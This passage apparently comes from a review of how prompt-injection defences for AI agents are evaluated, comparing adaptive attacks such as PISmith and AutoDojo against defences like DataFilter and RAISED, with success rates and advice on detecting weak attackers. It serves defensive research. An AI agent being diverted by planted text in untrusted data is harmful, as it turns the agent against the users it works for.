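He et al. left out systems such as CaMeL because they saw no fair way to compare them on current benchmarks. In some tasks, the agent can plan its actions in advance, so the planted text can't influence them. Other tasks can't be completed unless outside data affects the agent's choices. A fair test would need tasks in which both security and success depend on untrusted data.

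### When the attack fails

A low success rate for adaptive attacks can mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker is weak. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *RAISED* when they tested a method that trains an agent to behave the same way with and without planted text. Against static attacks on AgentDojo, the method lowered attack success on Gemma-4-12B from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the agent completed nearly as many tasks as before.

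Dhouib and colleagues then tried PISmith, an adaptive attack that learns from its successes. In most combinations of model and defence, it never succeeded during training, so it had nothing to learn from. They left the runs out of their results rather than present them as proof of robustness, and described robustness to adaptive attacks as an open question.

Their caution was justified, because attackers with the same budget can have very different success rates. *AutoDojo* compared its attack with four earlier adaptive ones, including PISmith, on GPT-4o-mini. Against DataFilter, the best of the four earlier attacks succeeded in 5.7% of cases, the static attack in 12.6%, and AutoDojo's in 33.4%. A tester who used only the earlier adaptive attacks would have wrongly concluded that DataFilter resists an attacker who adapts. PISmith did much better with the larger training budget its developers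 recommend.

An adaptive attack can also be weak. He and colleagues selected their 40 cases from those in which at least one simple static attack had worked on the undefended agent. One of their adaptive attacks, Genetic Search, succeeded in only 57.5% of these cases with Qwen3-4B undefended, so an attacker who tried each of the static attacks in turn would have succeeded more often.

Testers can check for a weak attacker by running the same attack, with the same budget, on the undefended agent and on a defence with a known weakness. If the attack fails on those too, its failure against a new defence is almost no evidence that the defence works. Testers should also let the attacker reuse any static attack that works. Even with these steps, a model as resistant as Claude Haiku 4.5 may yield too few successful attacks to compare defences. The tester would then need a stronger attacker or an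 agent that is easier to divert.
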